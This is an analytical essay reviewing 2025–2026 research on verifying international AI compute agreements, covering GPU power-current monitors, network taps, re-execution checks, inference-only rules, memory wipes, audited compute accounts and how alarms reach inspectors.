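A classifier can detect only the disguises its makers thought of. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead built the monitor from declared work. The operator declares what its chips will do, the verifier records their current while they do it, and any later current that looks different sets off an alarm. The verifier therefore needs no examples of forbidden work.

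Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip. For part of that time the chip trained a small model of 168 million parameters, sometimes with the training disguised. The rest of the time it did permitted work, sat idle or ran software unrelated to AI. He built the monitor from recordings of three declared activities: reading users' questions, writing answers and idling. Every second, the monitor scores how unusual the last five seconds of current look. It raises an alarm if three of five consecutive scores are too high.

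On the test day, he hid 192 episodes of training inside declared inference, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The recording cut off four, and the monitor detected the other 188. The median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 cases in which an alarm was already on when the episode started. In separate tests of five kinds of disguise, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training.

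The monitor also raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm came. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, but the test included less than half an hour of it, so the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour.

An alarm also doesn't mean anyone broke a rule. When the chip ran ordinary software that wasn't on the declaration, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a run that did the computations for training but discarded every update, so it produced no model. Kimpson compares his alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which requires inspectors to ask questions but proves nothing by itself.

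The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference, the recordings of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record a declared activity, the monitor can raise constant false alarms. When Kimpson left out idling, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but a corrupted reference is more dangerous because the fault is harder to notice. If the operator trains a model while the verifier records the reference, the monitor can accept training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. An honest mistake in setting the alarm's threshold can have the same effect. In one such test, the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

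Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the reference recordings and spread them over several days. In a rough test, a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Verifiers should also run known training on the chip from time to time to check that the alarm goes off, though a monitor that catches undisguised training may still miss a disguised run.

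These results come from one chip and one tiny model. An operator serving dozens of models would have to declare and record many more kinds of work, and Kimpson did not test the method under those conditions. His disguises also did not adapt to the monitor, whereas a government's would. Classifiers also have trouble with recordings from other laboratories. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published data and tried them on his own recordings. The one trained on disguises labelled every stretch in which the model was reading a question as training, and the other missed one of the disguised runs completely.

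### Eleven thousand alarms an hour

Frontier runs use many thousands of chips, so false alarms add up. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, or three a second, which is more than any inspectorate could investigate. At the upper limit for inference, 6.3 per chip per hour, the site would produce 630,000 an hour. The true rate for inference could be far lower, since Kimpson recorded no alarms during inference.

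Pooling the alarms should help, because a large training run would set off thousands of sensors at almost the same time, while a false alarm affects only one. The table assumes that each chip has one false alarm every 8.8 hours on average, and that false alarms on different chips are independent.

| When the site's alarm sounds | False alarms at a site with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Any chip raises an alarm | 11,000 an hour |
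| Four of the eight chips in one server raise alarms in the same minute | One every two months |
| 1,000 chips anywhere on the site raise alarms in the same minute | Practically none |

With these assumptions, an average of 189 chips would raise a false alarm in any given minute, well below a limit of 1,000. However, a small run could stay under that limit. This hardly matters for a threshold of 10^26 operations, which a run on 800 chips would need about ten years to reach. But the same run would reach 10^24, the threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in 36 days.

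The assumption of independence is the weak point, because chips at one site get the same software update on the same night. An operator might start serving a new model on 20,000 chips before anyone has recorded a reference for it, and all 20,000 would raise the alarm together, much as they would in a forbidden run. Operators could avoid some of these alarms by declaring changes in advance. Nobody has yet measured how often the rest would occur, since Kimpson never tested more than one chip at a time.

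### Recorders on the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a network tap, a device that reads passing traffic, on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that would be different if the data were altered. An auditor can later pick any hash and challenge the operator to send the data behind it to a secure checking facility. If the operator has changed the data since, its hash won't match the one the tap computed.

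The taps only collect evidence. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to decide which work a treaty should allow and whether the declared work complies. They also leave out the problem of undeclared computers.

The evidence must then be checked, usually by running part of the work again. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how governments that distrust each other could do this. The operator stores the data, and the verifier chooses a random part of it. That part goes into a sealed environment, which both sides have reason to accept because it gives the verifier only an answer in an agreed format. Computers there repeat the declared work and compare the results. For a chatbot, this means giving the same model the same questions and seeing whether it produces the same answers.

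According to the same overview, the sealed facility would not be connected to any outside network. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, could replace the repeated work if they become practical.

Re-running a small share of the work can be enough. If the verifier re-runs a share q of the records, chosen at random, the chance that k false records all escape is

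(1 − q)^k

If q is 0.1%, a single false record will almost certainly get through, but 2,300 false records have only a 10% chance of all getting through. A violator using a large cluster would probably need far more false records than that to account for a training run.

But the verifier learns this only after choosing the records and having the work repeated. If challenges go out once a week, a run of 4.5 days can start and finish between two of them. The evidence survives, as it would with Shavit's snapshots, but the verifier may find it too late to stop the run. Daily challenges would take little more work, because the verifier could spread the same number of checks over more days. The operator would then have to keep the data, the model and the software ready for checking at all times.

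Re-running declared work is most useful when combined with sensors. The verifier can measure how much computing the declared work needs and compare this with how busy the chips have been. Kimpson notes that estimates of hidden computing based on power use become much more precise once the verifier can do this.

### Allowing inference only

Most proposals depend on telling a permitted training run from a forbidden one. A simpler rule would ban all training on the chips at a monitored site and allow them only to answer questions, using models that the treaty permits. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo Design, a company that builds verification equipment, gives "only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim that a country might want to prove.

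*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, starts with this rule. Checks on training itself would come later, once they work. The plan combines several measures:

- Owners remove the fast network between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. Training needs it to combine the corrections that different racks have worked out, but inference mostly doesn't.
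- They limit how much data each rack can send over the remaining, slower network.
- From time to time they wipe everything stored in a rack, and load only approved models afterwards.
- Taps record the traffic, and the verifier re-runs a sample of it.

A rough calculation shows how network limits could slow training. Suppose a rack can send 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for text. One full set of corrections for a model with a trillion weights takes up at least a terabyte, at one byte per weight. Sending it would take about 28 hours, and 10,000 rounds would take 32 years. Newer training methods combine corrections less often and compress them, so the real delay would be much shorter. Memory wipes would help against these methods, because a rack would lose whatever it had learned since the last wipe but not yet sent.

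Wiping a rack and proving that it has been wiped is slow. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes the company's first attempts. The verifier sends a starting number, from which the machine must calculate enough other numbers to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations, with a deadline too short for the machine to recalculate them. If the answers arrive in time, the machine must have stored the numbers, which leaves no room for other data. The verifier has to wipe the whole system at once, because otherwise the owner could move data from one disk to another during the wipe.

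Amodo Design tested the method on hardware smaller than a rack. It first wiped a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, overwriting more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of the attached disk. It then measured the method's speed on a server with H200 chips and scaled the results up to the GB200, a newer Nvidia system.

Wiping one tray of a GB200 rack without disks would take about 43 minutes. Amodo Design filled a 1-terabyte disk in about an hour and 35 minutes, and at that speed filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system would take around 24 hours. The company expects that the software needed to run the wipe would leave less than a gigabyte or so unwiped. It plans to try writing to several disks in parallel and to study layouts that keep the disks away from the chips.

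Whether the method is practical depends on how long a wipe takes. A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3% of a rack's time. A 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14%, and would still leave a violator six days between wipes.

Lui (2026) raised a broader objection to the plan on 1 December. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, she warned against putting all or most technical and political bets on that approach. She doesn't call it useless, and she accepts that checks on training are arguably harder to build. But those checks would let some training continue, while inference-only verification mainly supports a coordinated pause. A treaty that permits runs below a compute threshold would therefore need another kind of check at any site where developers train smaller models.

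*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that current prototypes would probably be ineffective. They restrict communication between servers, but reinforcement learning needs little of it because much of the computing is inference, as with Olmo 3. A check that allows all inference could therefore allow much of the work that improves a model.

### How close the equipment is to use

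No country could install this equipment across its data centres today. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The equipment would let the data centres turn back on. This is a good reason to develop it before any treaty exists, since a government is more likely to accept a pause if its companies can keep serving customers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) similarly argues that investing in verification now can shape what is politically possible later.

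Testing by people who are trying to cheat may be the least developed part of this work. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one side builds a monitoring system and the other tries to break it. In the first version, a separate controller starts before the server, checks the server's built-in software and signs its power readings. The processors confirm which model they have loaded, and special network cards watch and limit traffic. The company cites an Amodo Design review that ranks adversarial testing among the weakest areas of the field. Results from such a project would be more informative than those from current experiments, in which the same researchers usually designed both the disguises and the detector.

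### Audited accounts of computing

A slower kind of monitoring covers a company's whole stock of chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants frontier AI companies to report regularly how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. The auditors would have to establish that the chips they know about did what the company claims, and that the company isn't using any chips they don't know about.

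Lifland argues that almost every proposal to slow AI development needs chip monitoring, including proposals to require approval before training runs. Approving a run means little if the company can train something else on unmonitored chips. He also thinks that delaying only training runs would let better methods accumulate unused. Rivals could steal those methods in the meantime, and the next approved run could bring a sudden jump in ability.

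Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe what such accounts could look like. The company records every job in a database, with the type of chip, the hours used, the person responsible, the model and the data. Each job counts either as capabilities research, meaning work on making AI more capable, or as something else, and the public sees the percentages. In their example, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. They propose capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027, and roughly estimate that AI research by AI systems would then take off a year later.

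Larsen and Dean admit that basic logging would not be enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to misreport. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

With an error of 6%, the accounts would be good enough to show whether a company had roughly kept to a 15% cap, but a forbidden training run can be smaller than the error. For a company that owns the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, 6% is 30,000 chips, which could complete 10^26 operations in about 96 days, or 10^24 in a day. Inspectors could use the accounts to choose which sites need a sensor or a visit, and the accounts would make a long run harder to explain. But because they arrive after the fact, inspectors would rarely get them in time to stop a short run.

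### Who receives the alarm

Even with an alarm after three seconds, most of the delay would remain. On the earlier assumptions, access, examination of the site and the government's response would still take 15.5 days. That is soon enough to stop a 29-day run about halfway through, but too late for an 11-day run. Inspectors already at the site would save the five days of access. A 2.3-day run would still finish long before anyone ordered it to stop, because the decision alone takes longer than the run.

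The delay also depends on where the sensors send their readings. If the readings go to the national authority to be checked and passed on, they still travel through the government, and the process may have gained a step. A government that was itself running the forbidden job could pass on nothing. Notifying the international inspectors at the same time as the government would prevent both problems, as it would for developers' paperwork, although the government could still keep the inspectors out.

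Gargiulo and Kulp expect that an outside probe would belong to the auditor, and that the regulator would probably have to monitor it continuously on site. If the regulator is national, foreign inspectors get the readings second-hand. With network taps, the auditor has the hashes from the start but depends on the operator for the data behind them. The auditor would know immediately if the operator refused to hand over the data, but only the operator's government could act on the refusal.

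Under the whole-lab inspection that AI Frontiers proposes, records of chip use would go straight to the other country's inspectors. Those records would come from the companies' own software, so inspectors would want some independent sensors to check them against. The article considers privacy-preserving tools desirable but argues that governments can start a slowdown without waiting for them.

Governments have a fair reason to examine the data before it leaves the country. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier studies in which physical signals from chips revealed a model's design and even its weights, or the text that users had typed. A foreign inspectorate with a live feed from every chip might therefore learn much more than whether someone was training. One solution would be to analyse the readings on site and send only the result, "as declared" or "not as declared", to both the government and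 the inspectorate. The raw recording would stay under seal until inspectors arrived. Both sides would need to inspect the equipment that produces the result and protect it from tampering, so that each could trust it.

The treaty would also have to specify what happens after an alarm. It could require the operator to stop the flagged job immediately and keep its saved weights in place until inspectors had an explanation. No data centre could work under that rule with 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the rule would need a pooled alarm and a short list of accepted explanations. Operators would also want compensation for false alarms. An automatic stop is about the only response fast enough for a run of 2.3 days, because the run would finish while a government took time to consider the case.

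A government could still ignore the alarm and let the job continue. The other parties would then know within minutes that thousands of chips were running undeclared work. They could decide whether to resume their own training, but without knowing whether the work was a forbidden run or a customer's new software.
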